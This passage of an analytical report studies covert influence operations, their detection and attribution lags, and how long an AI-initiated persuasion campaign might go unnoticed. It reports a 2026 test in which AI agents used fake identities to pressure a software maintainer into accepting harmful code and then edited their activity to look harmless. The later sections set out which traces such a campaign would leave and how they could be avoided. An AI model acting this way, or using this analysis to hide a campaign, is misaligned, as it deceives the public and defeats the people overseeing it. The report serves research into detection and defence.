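The prompts also connected the user to Spamouflage. The user described a website that published dissidents' personal information under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. An X account that used the hashtag had also attacked Safeguard Defenders, the human rights group that Spamouflage's operators harassed in 2022. OpenAI connected the user to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta had described Spamouflage's operators in similar terms in 2023.

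According to the user's reports, 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and other provinces had similar teams. This would fit an FBI agent's earlier estimate that hundreds of officers across China took part. According to one report, more than 50,000 posts had appeared on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

Staff who write reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, as the Social Design Agency may have done in the Doppelganger case. OpenAI could check some claims by finding the hashtag or a fake obituary online, but could not confirm others, such as the staff numbers. The low response figures are more believable because the user had little reason to invent them.

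OpenAI found similar management documents in other cases. From October 2025, a network with operators in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day. On 14 and 15 October, the operators had registered a set of Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, a little over four months before OpenAI exposed them. The network's Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news outlets apparently published its articles.

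OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese users who posed as Americans worried about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, and OpenAI concluded from these that they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. A platform that had only their login records might have learned that they were in China but not who was paying them. OpenAI did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

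### Campaigns beyond a provider's view

A provider sees only the requests sent to its own models. The American reply network began with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, an openly released model whose developer had tuned it to refuse fewer requests. People can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where no AI company could examine their prompts or ban their accounts. The network posted much more after the switch, though the approaching presidential debate may explain the increase.

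Chinese operators have also used models that OpenAI cannot monitor. The reports in the Takaichi case described local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of the campaign because one person also asked ChatGPT for help with planning and paperwork. If that person had used only local models, OpenAI would have had no prompts to alert it to the campaign.

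Operators can also divide their work among several accounts, or among several companies' models, in which case each company sees only part of it. Anthropic reported that a man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake political news. The California television station KERO reported that many of the scammers and state operators OpenAI had caught used ChatGPT alongside other models, such as Claude or DeepSeek.

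Tips between companies can partly solve this problem. OpenAI warned Anthropic about people who had returned to its service after a ban, which led Anthropic to an operator who wrote fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. OpenAI began investigating a pro-Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. Outside researchers also help. The research group All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian operator in the Central African Republic.

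ChatGPT was a small part of the Burke Institute operation, but its use led investigators to the rest. The operators used it to promote the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, while related Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. If the operators had written their promotional posts themselves, OpenAI would probably have had no reason to examine the site.

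A provider may also ban an operator without telling anyone. The operator can then move to another service, and researchers do not know to look for it. Even companies that publish reports leave out many cases. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, and a network it banned in December 2025 could have remained unknown to the public until the following September.

### Whether these campaigns are caught early

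| Campaign | First known activity | Exposure | Exposed by | Main evidence | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to American politicians | 23 January 2024 | 30 September 2024 | Linvill and Warren | Software errors visible in posts | 8 months |
| PRISONBREAK | January 2025 | 2 October 2025 | Fittarelli and colleagues | Posting times and account details | 8 to 9 months |
| Burke Institute | February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | OpenAI | Prompts and copied articles | 18 months, or 11 from the earliest sampled article |
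| LKM Company's news sites | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | Anthropic | Prompts and shared hosting | About 15 months |
| Defence of Konstantin Rudnev | 14 October 2025 | 25 February 2026 | OpenAI | Prompts matched to public posts | 4 months |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Late October 2025 | 25 February 2026 | OpenAI | A user's status reports | 4 months |

All six delays are much shorter than the five years and four months of Secondary Infektion. This could mean that AI-assisted campaigns are caught early, since model providers now watch for them as well as platforms and researchers. Platforms remove some crude accounts almost at once. After X announced that it had found Chinese accounts campaigning against American data centres, Linvill identified at least 59 with no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended them before they gained a following, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese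 bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

But the table shows little evidence that access to prompts shortens the delay. The four campaigns that AI companies exposed ran for between four and 18 months before exposure, while the two that university researchers exposed ran for eight or nine. Six cases are too few for a firm comparison, and the companies may have stopped some campaigns long before they published anything. Doppelganger and Peace Data were also exposed within a year, without access to prompts.

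Several of the operators also made avoidable mistakes. Filippo Menczer, a researcher at Indiana University, found more than 1,000 AI-driven accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams in mid-2023. He writes in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* that he could identify them because their programmers had been "a bit sloppy". The American reply network published its model's notes, and the user in the Takaichi case gave a foreign company a status report that named the campaign's hashtag. An operator who checked every post and used only a local model would have avoided both mistakes.

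The campaigns are also too recent for anyone to have observed a very long delay before exposure. A campaign that began in January 2024 could have run for at most two years and nine months by October 2026. If it stayed hidden for as long as Secondary Infektion did, the public would first hear of it in May 2029.

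## How the delays compare and what the record leaves out

The delay between first known activity and exposure ranges from three or four months for Doppelganger to almost 16 years for the Congress for Cultural Freedom. The table lists the 18 operations with usable dates, from the longest delay to the shortest. "Russia only" means investigators named the country but not the organisation, and a dash marks a case without a firm attribution.

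| Operation | First known activity | Exposure | Detection lag | Attribution lag | First exposer | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | June 1950 | 27 April 1966 | 15 years 10 months | 15 years 10 months | *The New York Times* | Press inquiries |
| Indian Chronicles | 2005 | 26 November 2019 | About 14 years | About 14 years | EU DisinfoLab | Website registrations |
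| Iranian broadcaster's network | 2011 | 5 May 2020 | About 9 years | About 9 years | Facebook | Private account records |
| Secondary Infektion | January 2014 | 6 May 2019 | 5 years 4 months | 5 years 4 months (Russia only) | Facebook | Undisclosed at first; later, forgeries and single-use accounts |
| Pro-American accounts | October 2017 | 24 August 2022 | 4 years 10 months | 5 years 1 month | Twitter and Meta | Account data and posting patterns |
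| Ghostwriter | Summer 2016 | 28 July 2020 | About 4 years | About 5 years | Mandiant | Links between separate incidents |
| Internet Research Agency's American accounts | April 2014 | 6 September 2017 | 3 years 5 months | 3 years 10 months | Facebook | Advertising records |
| Spamouflage | April 2017 | August 2019 | 2 years 4 months | 6 years 4 months (Chinese police) | Twitter | Account data |
| Burke Institute | February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | 18 months | 18 months (Russia only) | OpenAI | Prompts and copied articles |
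| LKM Company's news sites | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | About 15 months | About 15 months | Anthropic | Prompts and shared hosting |
| PRISONBREAK | January 2025 | 2 October 2025 | 8 to 9 months | — | Citizen Lab | Posting times and account details |
| Ghanaian network | Second half of 2019 | 12 March 2020 | Under 9 months | Under 9 months | CNN, with Clemson University | Reporting on a fake charity |
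| Replies to American politicians | 23 January 2024 | 30 September 2024 | 8 months | — | Clemson University | Software errors visible in posts |
| Peace Data | End of 2019 | 1 September 2020 | About 8 months | About 8 months | Facebook | A tip from the FBI |
| Zurich experiment | November 2024 | 26 April 2025 | 5 to 6 months | 5 to 6 months | The forum's moderators | The researchers' own message |
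| Campaign against Takaichi | Late October 2025 | 25 February 2026 | 4 months | 4 months | OpenAI | A user's status reports |
| Defence of Konstantin Rudnev | 14 October 2025 | 25 February 2026 | 4 months | — | OpenAI | Prompts matched to public posts |
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | 30 August 2022 | 3 to 4 months | About 7 months | t-online | Cloned websites |

Some positions depend on the choice of date. If BuzzFeed's June 2014 article counted as the exposure, the Internet Research Agency's American accounts would move from seventh place to last. The 18 operations are also among the best documented, not a random sample. Facebook alone had removed 150 campaigns in about four years, according to Axios' *Facebook says U.S. is the top target of disinformation campaigns* (2021). The table's average would therefore be weak evidence about operations in general.

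Platforms were the first to expose six of the operations, AI companies four, outside researchers four, and journalists three. The Zurich experiment's own researchers disclosed it. No government was the first to expose any of the operations, although a tip from the FBI led Facebook to Peace Data. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) credits outside partners or published reporting with helping to find at least 10 of 17 networks. A platform that seems quick to find operations may therefore depend on a journalist or a small research group for its first lead.

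In eight cases, whoever exposed the operation could also name the people or organisation responsible at the time. The longest gap between exposure and naming those responsible was four years, for Spamouflage.

### What the short and long delays have in common

Only Doppelganger clearly supports the idea that impersonation leads to early exposure. Secondary Infektion and Ghostwriter also forged documents in the names of real people and institutions, some of whom objected publicly, yet both ran for four years or more. Doppelganger may have been exposed sooner because its web addresses led investigators from one forgery to the next.

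Paid advertising helped investigators in two cases. Facebook found the Internet Research Agency's accounts through its own advertising sales, but by then the agency had been buying advertisements for 27 months. DFRLab found some of Doppelganger's Pages in Meta's public advertisement library. The Iranian broadcaster and Spamouflage also bought a few advertisements, but nothing suggests that this exposed them any sooner.

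Nearly every modern operation used large platforms, whether it was exposed quickly or slowly, so platform use doesn't explain much of the difference in delays. The Iranian network used Facebook on and off for nine years. It was exposed only after the company assigned people to look for such activity, which probably mattered more than the platform's size.

Secondary Infektion is the only case that links single-use accounts to a long delay. Doppelganger's operators also abandoned many of their Facebook Pages after one post, but t-online exposed them within four months. Secondary Infektion also spread its posts over more than 300 platforms, many of them small, and one case can't show whether this or the single-use accounts protected it. The Indian network used hundreds of websites and ran even longer before exposure, but LKM Company's 70 sites ran for only about 15 months.

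The two longest operations both worked through real institutions, which may have helped them last, but two cases are weak evidence, and Peace Data hired real journalists and still lasted only about eight months. A website that is a few months old may be easier to doubt than an association with a Paris office and famous contributors. Each of these patterns rests on a few cases at most, and most have at least one counterexample.

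### The Princeton dataset

Researchers at Princeton University have built a larger collection. Its first edition, *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Martin and Shapiro, 2019), covers only campaigns by one state against another, with content disguised as local. Martin and Shapiro examined 463 news stories and work by two university research groups, found 93 candidates, and kept the 53 that met the definition, each with at least three sources. These efforts targeted 24 countries between 2013 and 2018, and Russia ran 72% of them. They lasted 2.2 years on average, with a median of two.

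The second edition, *Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020), covers 76 foreign efforts and adds 20 domestic ones, in which governments targeted their own citizens. The mean duration of the foreign efforts rose to 2.7 years, but the median was still two. Domestic efforts lasted 4.5 years on average, with a median of four. The journal version, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset*, extends the collection to early 2021 and includes 78 foreign and 25 domestic efforts.

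The dataset counts each combination of attacker, target and political goal as a separate effort, so one organisation can appear many times. For example, Russia's campaigns to polarise American politics and to discredit Donald Trump's conservative critics are separate entries. Fourteen of the 53 efforts in the first edition were Russian efforts against the United States, so the average depends heavily on a few operators with many entries.

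Martin and Shapiro's figure of 2.2 years measures the time from an operation's first known activity to its last, which can be much longer or much shorter than the time before exposure. Their codebook has fields for when an effort started and ended, but none for when the public learned of it. Doppelganger was exposed after three to four months and was still active four years later. The Iranian broadcaster's campaign for Ron Paul ended within months in 2012, but the public didn't learn of it until 2020.

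Some domestic efforts were hardly secret. Vietnam's military set up a unit called Task Force 47 to promote the Communist Party and attack its opponents online, and Martin and colleagues cite an army official who saw no reason to hide it. Such a unit could run for ten years even if it was detected almost immediately.

The data also stop before many of the efforts do. Of the 53 efforts in the first edition, 32 were last seen in 2018, the final year it covered. Some may have ended then, but others continued, so 2.2 years is probably too low even as a measure of duration. The second edition covered another year, which may be one reason its mean was higher.

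### Why known delays look too short

A collection of exposed operations leaves out those that are still hidden, which tend to have long delays. Statisticians call the resulting bias truncation.

Suppose that 100 operations start on the same day. Investigators expose 50 of them after one year and the other 50 after eight. The true mean detection lag is:

(50 × 1 + 50 × 8) ÷ 100 = 4.5 years

A researcher who collects the known cases in year five will find only the first 50, all with a lag of one year, and will report a mean of one year. The dates are all correct, so more careful research into those 50 cases wouldn't fix the error, which comes from missing the 50 that nobody has exposed yet. If the researcher repeats the work in year nine, the mean will be 4.5 years.

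Comparing two periods can be even more misleading. Suppose two identical such groups of operations start in January 2014 and January 2021, and someone compares them in October 2026. By then investigators have exposed the whole 2014 group, with a mean lag of 4.5 years. They have exposed only half of the 2021 group, with a mean lag of one year, and won't expose the rest until January 2029. Detection would seem to have become more than four times as fast, even though both groups take equally long to expose in full.

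The two Princeton editions show how incomplete the record for recent years can be. The first listed six foreign efforts that started in 2018, and the second, 13 months later, listed 13. The count for 2017 rose from 12 to 18, while the count for 2014 stayed at nine. Of the 20 older efforts that the second edition added, 12 relied on information released after late June 2019. The team also accepted five cases it had previously rejected and counted two more goals of already known Iranian campaigns as separate efforts, so not all of the growth came from new exposures.

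In September 2020, Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt reported in *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly* that only Russia had started new foreign efforts in 2019, the most recent year in their data, and only three of them, compared with eight the year before. They called this promising and suggested that something was holding countries back.

Truncation alone could produce such a drop. The same article mentions news from that month that the Internet Research Agency had been recruiting writers for fake news sites. This was the Peace Data operation, which started around the end of 2019 but became public four weeks after the second edition. Part of the drop may still have been real, because the journal version contains only two more foreign efforts than the second edition. But the journal version covers only about another year, which is too short for operations like Secondary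 Infektion to come to light.

### Whether delays have shortened since 2017

In the comparison table, all eight operations that began before 2018 ran for more than two years before exposure, and all ten that began in 2019 or later ran for 18 months or less. But seven of those ten are in the table because their operators used language models, and campaigns that recent have not had time for a very long delay, so the table may overstate how much faster exposure has become.

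A fairer comparison gives every operation the same amount of time to be found, here four years. Of the operations that began from 2014 to 2017, two clearly came to light within that limit, the Internet Research Agency after three years and five months and Spamouflage after two years and four months. Ghostwriter took almost exactly four years. The Ghanaian network, Peace Data and Doppelganger, the three operations in the table that began between 2019 and October 2022, all came to light within nine months.

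Comparing only operations exposed within four years corrects for the fact that recent operations haven't had time to show long delays, and the newer delays are still shorter. However, the comparison covers only five operations, and two of the three newer ones belonged to an organisation whose habits investigators already knew. It also leaves out Secondary Infektion and the pro-American accounts, which began in the earlier period and stayed hidden for more than four years. Similar operations that began in 2021 might not become public until 2026 or later.

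Other facts also suggest that detection has improved. By 2020 Facebook had a team looking for such networks and was acting on outside tips. It also said it was building partnerships to find campaigns earlier, though this was an aim rather than a measured result. But the pro-American accounts lasted almost five years, even though they began tweeting in October 2017, a month after Facebook announced it had found the Internet Research Agency's network.

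Platforms and researchers have probably become quicker at finding new networks run by operators they already know. The evidence doesn't show that the average delay has fallen across all operations, because nobody knows how many recent ones are still hidden.

### Where investigators look

The Princeton team began its search with 13 news outlets that publish in English, then used reports in Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian to check the candidates it found. A campaign in Hindi or Indonesian was unlikely to become a candidate unless an English-language outlet or researcher had noticed it.

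The recorded cases changed quickly when investigators looked elsewhere. The first edition had one African case, but nearly half of the new foreign efforts in the second targeted Africa. Many came from two Facebook takedowns in 2019. The August takedown helped Martin and colleagues identify seven efforts by Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The dataset dates three of these, all aimed at Libyan politics, from 2013. If that takedown first exposed the three, they had run for about six years by then. Russia's share of all foreign efforts fell from 72% to 64% between the editions, perhaps only because researchers had started to study other countries.

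Western governments have received less attention. In a passage quoted by SC Media, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that research had "overwhelmingly focused" on authoritarian states such as Russia, China and Iran. Counts can also omit domestic campaigns in democracies. Axios reported that Facebook had found a significant number of campaigns against Americans from inside the United States. The Princeton dataset excludes India's two main parties, despite their long use of influence operations, because it covers governments rather than parties competing in a democracy.

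### What platforms choose to publish

Martin and colleagues found that 86% of foreign efforts used Twitter and 70% used Facebook. They warn that these figures may partly reflect how much data the two companies had released. Facebook and Twitter announced 147 takedowns of influence operations between 2018 and 2020, according to Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020*. A company that announces no takedowns contributes no exposure dates, even if it hosts or removes many operations.

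Twitter's record became much thinner after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The day before the purchase, the company gave outside researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. In 2026 X announced its first public takedown in years, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and that about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy, but it did not explain what the others had done.

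Some networks stayed on X after another company had exposed them. In late 2023 Meta named 90 accounts on X connected to networks it had removed, according to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. The Stanford Internet Observatory later found dozens of these accounts still active, including 81 linked to China, DiResta writes. These accounts might have no exposure date if Meta had not investigated.

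DiResta helped to run the observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024 before it closed. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, has also shut down. DiResta, who has an obvious interest in the dispute, blames political pressure for both closures. Whatever the cause, they have reduced the capacity to investigate these operations. The observatory was one of the three organisations that produced half of the reports Pamment and Smith reviewed. With fewer people looking, more long-running operations may stay hidden, so the average delay among known operations could fall while the true average rises.

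A second dataset has many of the same gaps. Fulde-Hardy's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) Activities Targeting Elections (2014-2024)* covers 81 foreign campaigns around 58 elections and referendums. She cautions that the record depends on whether investigators could get the data, understand them, and find political and economic support for publishing. She started from earlier collections, including Princeton's, so an operation missing from those could easily be missing from hers.

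### Operations that nobody finds

Operations can stay hidden in private messages. Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro (2019), presenting the first Princeton edition, listed activity on services such as Signal and WhatsApp among the things that were still hard to observe. In the second edition, WhatsApp appears in 5% of the foreign efforts and 35% of the domestic ones. Foreign operators may use WhatsApp less, or outsiders may rarely find out when they use it.

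Other operations may have ended before anyone was looking for them. Facebook found the 2012 campaign for Ron Paul because the same network was still active eight years later. If the operators had stopped after the primaries, investigators in 2020 would have had much less reason to examine their old accounts. Investigators came across the Indian network and the CIA's funding while looking into other matters. No one knows how many similar operations went undiscovered, and the known cases can't be used to estimate the number.

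## How late an AI-run persuasion campaign might be noticed

People started all the known operations, whether for a government, a company, a political movement or a university study. In a persuasion-led AI campaign, an AI system would start the operation itself, pursuing aims nobody had given it and seeking power mainly by winning people over, not by hacking or using weapons. For instance, it might invent hundreds of citizens who oppose a planned limit on AI, or pay a real think tank to argue against the limit. Nobody has publicly documented such a campaign, so the operations that people ran are the best available guide to how long one might last.

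### Finding the accounts and finding who started them

Investigators could find and publicly expose the accounts without realising that an AI system had started the campaign. Exposure would end the detection lag, but discovering that an AI started the campaign is closer to attribution, which came four years after exposure in the case of Spamouflage.

AI-generated posts would not show whether a person or an AI started the campaign. Meta finds AI-generated content in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). A person can ask a model to write posts, or can give a goal to an agent (a program built on a model that operates software by itself) and let it run the whole campaign. An agent that had chosen the goal itself could produce the same accounts. To tell the difference, investigators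 would need the system's instructions and a record of its actions, and they would have to show that nobody had asked for the campaign. The lack of a written order would prove little, because someone could have given the order elsewhere.

The accounts in one Iranian network revealed little about how it was run. In August 2026 Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as people in the United States and posted memes and anti-Republican views, according to JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users*. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them. Axios did not find the tactics especially novel. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* describes what is almost certainly the same network, and quotes officials and researchers who said that AI agents had opened the fake accounts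 on their own.

The officials attributed the campaign to the Iranian state, and they might well have done so even if an AI agent on an Iranian government server had chosen the aim without being told to. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company caught running a campaign could claim that its software had acted alone. People familiar with another of these campaigns traced it to the Israeli firm IntelEye, and a co-founder said it was an experiment to test the safety of AI models. Outsiders would find it hard to check such an explanation.

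### Fake identities in a July 2026 test

AI agents have already used fake identities to put pressure on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a cyber-security challenge 122 times. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

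The most serious case involved an agent that tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

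### Which traces would remain

Employees, job applicants and leaked files revealed much of what the public knows about the Internet Research Agency and the company behind Doppelganger. An AI system working alone would have no staff who could resign or talk to a reporter. It would probably still need written plans, because agents that work together for months have to record what they have done, and those files could leak. If the system hired people, they could leak information too, but they might describe a strange employer without guessing that it was an AI system. Peace Data's freelance writers, for instance, didn't know who employed them and thought they were working for a news website.

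An AI-run campaign would still involve payments, because the model has to run on somebody's computers and the campaign may also need servers, phone numbers or advertisements. The AI system would have to pay through a person's account, with stolen card details or in cryptocurrency, all of which leave records. But investigators seldom look at such records until something else makes them suspicious. Facebook, for example, searched its advertising sales for Russian buyers only after people had asked about such buyers. If the system secretly used its developer's computers, it would not need to pay for them, so the developer would have to notice the unexplained use.

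Investigators could expose an AI system through its websites, as they did Doppelganger and the Indian network, if it registered them as carelessly. But software could create a separate identity for each purchase with little extra effort. A system could also do without websites by posting only on other people's platforms.

Investigators found much of Spamouflage through repeated text, the most important clue they would lose in an AI-run campaign. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detection generally depends on finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. A language model can give each account its own wording, slang and posting rhythm.

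An AI agent with a reliable memory can also keep a persona's life story consistent. Fortune (2024) described a Spamouflage persona called Harlan, who gave his age as 29 and a few months later claimed to be 31 and from Florida.

Models leave some traces of their own. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked instructions and repetitive text from one AI-driven campaign to reconstruct how its operators generated the material. Such traces may depend on careless programming. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), Menczer writes that some of the cryptocurrency bots he found in 2023 could be identified because they posted ChatGPT's refusals to carry out a request. Botometer, his team's tool for detecting automated accounts, could not distinguish the bots from people, and models trained to recognise AI-written text also failed.

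Posting times helped investigators with Spamouflage and the pro-American accounts, but in an AI-run campaign they would no longer show when anyone worked. An agent doesn't work in shifts, and it could post on the daily schedule of whichever city its persona claimed to live in.

Whether anyone complained would depend on what the system did. T-online exposed Doppelganger because someone had copied its website, but if a system invented all of its characters, no real person or outlet could complain of being impersonated. But a persuasion campaign has to approach people, and some of them will be suspicious, as the software maintainer was. The Iranian accounts asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate with them, and Axios reports that none of these attempts succeeded. Suspicious people may just ignore the message, though, and the campaign comes to light only if some of them report it to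 someone who can compare their experiences.

Platforms' private records are probably the most durable evidence, because each account needs a registration and an internet connection however well an agent writes. Reddit blocked most of the Zurich researchers' accounts, although users apparently did not complain about the comments. Operators can make these records less useful by taking over existing accounts. Cyber Security News, citing the company TwoSixTech, reports that Russian and Chinese operators on X have been reusing old accounts for new campaigns.

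Model providers' records would be the most useful evidence of who started the campaign, because they could show whether a person had asked for it. A system running a downloaded model would leave no such records with a provider. According to The Indian Express, the agents in the 2026 campaigns by Iran, China and Israeli groups ran on freely available Chinese models, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards.

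### The conflict between secrecy and reach

Some might expect an AI-run campaign to be discovered early because a campaign can't easily be both secret and influential. To win people over, an account usually has to last, take a consistent position and attract attention, which all helps investigators. Secondary Infektion stayed hidden for years but had almost no readers, while the Internet Research Agency's popular pages were still up when Facebook finally looked for them. An AI system seeking power would need supporters, so it would have to accept a similar risk of exposure.

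The Congress for Cultural Freedom largely escaped this conflict because the CIA needed to conceal only the source of its funding. Few operators could set up such an arrangement.

Schroeder and colleagues give reasons to think that AI could weaken the conflict online as well. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- The agents keep persistent identities and memories.
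- They work toward shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt to people's reactions and to the platform as they go.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

An adversary with an AI swarm could run thousands of believable personas, far more than people had time to build by hand. Each persona could spend months talking about football or gardening before it mentioned politics. Ten thousand personas with 200 followers each would have two million followers in total, counting some people more than once, but no single account would be big enough to interest a journalist.

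Large numbers also make it more likely that someone will notice something. Suppose that readers have a 1% chance each year of recognising any given persona as fake, and that these chances are independent. With n personas, the chance that they recognise at least one within a year is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 63% for 100 personas and more than 99.9% for 1,000. A large swarm would therefore lose some personas. But a detected persona exposes the campaign only if it leads investigators to the others. Readers recognised individual Secondary Infektion posts for years without finding the rest. A swarm's secrecy would depend more on how little its personas had in common than on how convincing each one was.

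The personas in an AI-run campaign would always share a purpose. If thousands of apparent strangers all adopted the same view of the same bill, an investigator might become suspicious even if every post were different. But a genuine popular movement can look the same, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. An AI system could also spread its goal over many smaller issues, so that no two personas argued for quite the same thing. The campaign would then be harder to find, but also slower to achieve anything.

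### Doubts about swarms

There is little evidence of full swarms outside simulations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which builds on the definition by Schroeder and colleagues, finds that the components are emerging but nobody has yet proven wide use of fully autonomous networks. It also distinguishes swarms from fake personas that people substantially direct, though outsiders can rarely tell the two apart.

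The Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026 come closest to an AI-run persuasion campaign. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer version of the Indian Express report, says AI agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. It also calls the campaigns crude, so they do not show that a swarm of AI agents can stay hidden.

The lack of known swarms is not strong evidence that none exist. Schroeder and colleagues give no timeline for their arrival. Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* reports that nobody knows to what extent operators may already have deployed them, because they would be hard to detect.

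USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated version of X with ten AI agents as influence operators and 40 as ordinary users. The operators had to promote a fictitious candidate and spread a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular strategy sessions. The researchers found that the agents could coordinate without human direction, and got consistent results with 500 agents. But the ordinary users were also language models, so the study can't show whether real people would believe the operators or notice them.

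Others doubt that such campaigns achieve much. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues point out that 1% of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter content in 2016, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as showing the limits of human labour, which AI could overcome. But perhaps strangers on social media rarely change anyone's vote, in which case adding more of them would not help a campaign.

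If that is right, an AI-run campaign would be less dangerous but might take longer to notice. Obscurity helped protect Secondary Infektion and the pro-American accounts from exposure, and an AI system that persuaded nobody could be just as hard to find. A system that targeted a few dozen influential people instead of a mass audience would be more worrying, because its small reach would no longer mean that it had failed.

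Some experienced operators already seem to be posting less. According to Cyber Security News, TwoSixTech found that Russian and Chinese operators on X halved their output and improved its quality between 2024 and 2026. Each group had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout. These figures exclude any better-hidden accounts that the company's method could not recognise.

### American cuts and European rules

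The United States now has fewer people looking for covert campaigns than in 2024. The Global Engagement Center and the Stanford Internet Observatory have closed. A tip from the FBI had led Facebook to Peace Data, but Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the bureau's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.

The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* says that the federal institutions responsible for tracking these operations are in transition, with no successor in place. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* finds that Washington reduced its ability to counter Chinese campaigns while AI was improving them.

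Academic researchers have also lost data. Menczer's team found the cryptocurrency bots shortly before X ended free academic access, and he writes that researchers no longer have the platform data they need to detect and monitor such networks. He also says that the US government has defunded research on the subject. Menczer works in the field and so has an interest in its funding, but the loss of data would matter even if the funding had continued. For example, Graphika might never have found Spamouflage without the tweets that Twitter published in 2019.

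Europe has moved in the other direction. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) describes three measures. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, including disinformation. The AI Act sets transparency rules for AI-generated content and bans certain manipulative techniques. The European Centre for Democratic Resilience is meant to improve coordination and early warning among member states.

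Mako argues that these measures deal mostly with individual pieces of content and platforms' compliance, and overlook networks of agents. He adds that the centre lacks both the technical capacity and the mandate to run sustained tests of defences against such networks. The problem is already large enough to justify the effort, since one in four foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools.

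Schroeder and colleagues go further, proposing that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for unusual coordination and submit to public audits, and that researchers test detectors against simulated swarms. They also want an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified incident reports. The network might reduce linkage blindness, because someone would be responsible for comparing isolated reports. The proposals target people who use swarms, but most would work equally well against a system acting by itself.

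### Three ranges

The delay would depend largely on how the AI system behaved. The ranges below assume that an AI campaign would resemble the cases listed and that investigators would be about as effective as they were in those cases.

| Conduct | Closest cases and their detection lags | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Crude mass posting | Doppelganger (3 to 4 months), the campaign against Takaichi (4 months), replies to American politicians (8 months), Spamouflage (2 years 4 months) | 3 months to 2½ years |
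| Careful, low-profile posting | LKM Company's news sites (15 months), pro-American accounts (4 years 10 months), Secondary Infektion (5 years 4 months), Iranian broadcaster's network (9 years) | 1 to 9 years |
| Work through real people and institutions | Peace Data (8 months), Burke Institute (18 months), Indian Chronicles (14 years), Congress for Cultural Freedom (15 years 10 months) | 8 months to 16 years |

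Crude posting is the most likely to be noticed early, and the evidence for this range is the most recent. The Iranian agents' accounts, for example, were active in the first half of 2026 and Meta reported the network in August, so they probably lasted less than eight months. An AI system might post this way if it planned poorly or did not care about being caught. But it would be risky to rely on the short end of the range, because Spamouflage went unexposed for more than two years despite its operators' obvious mistakes.

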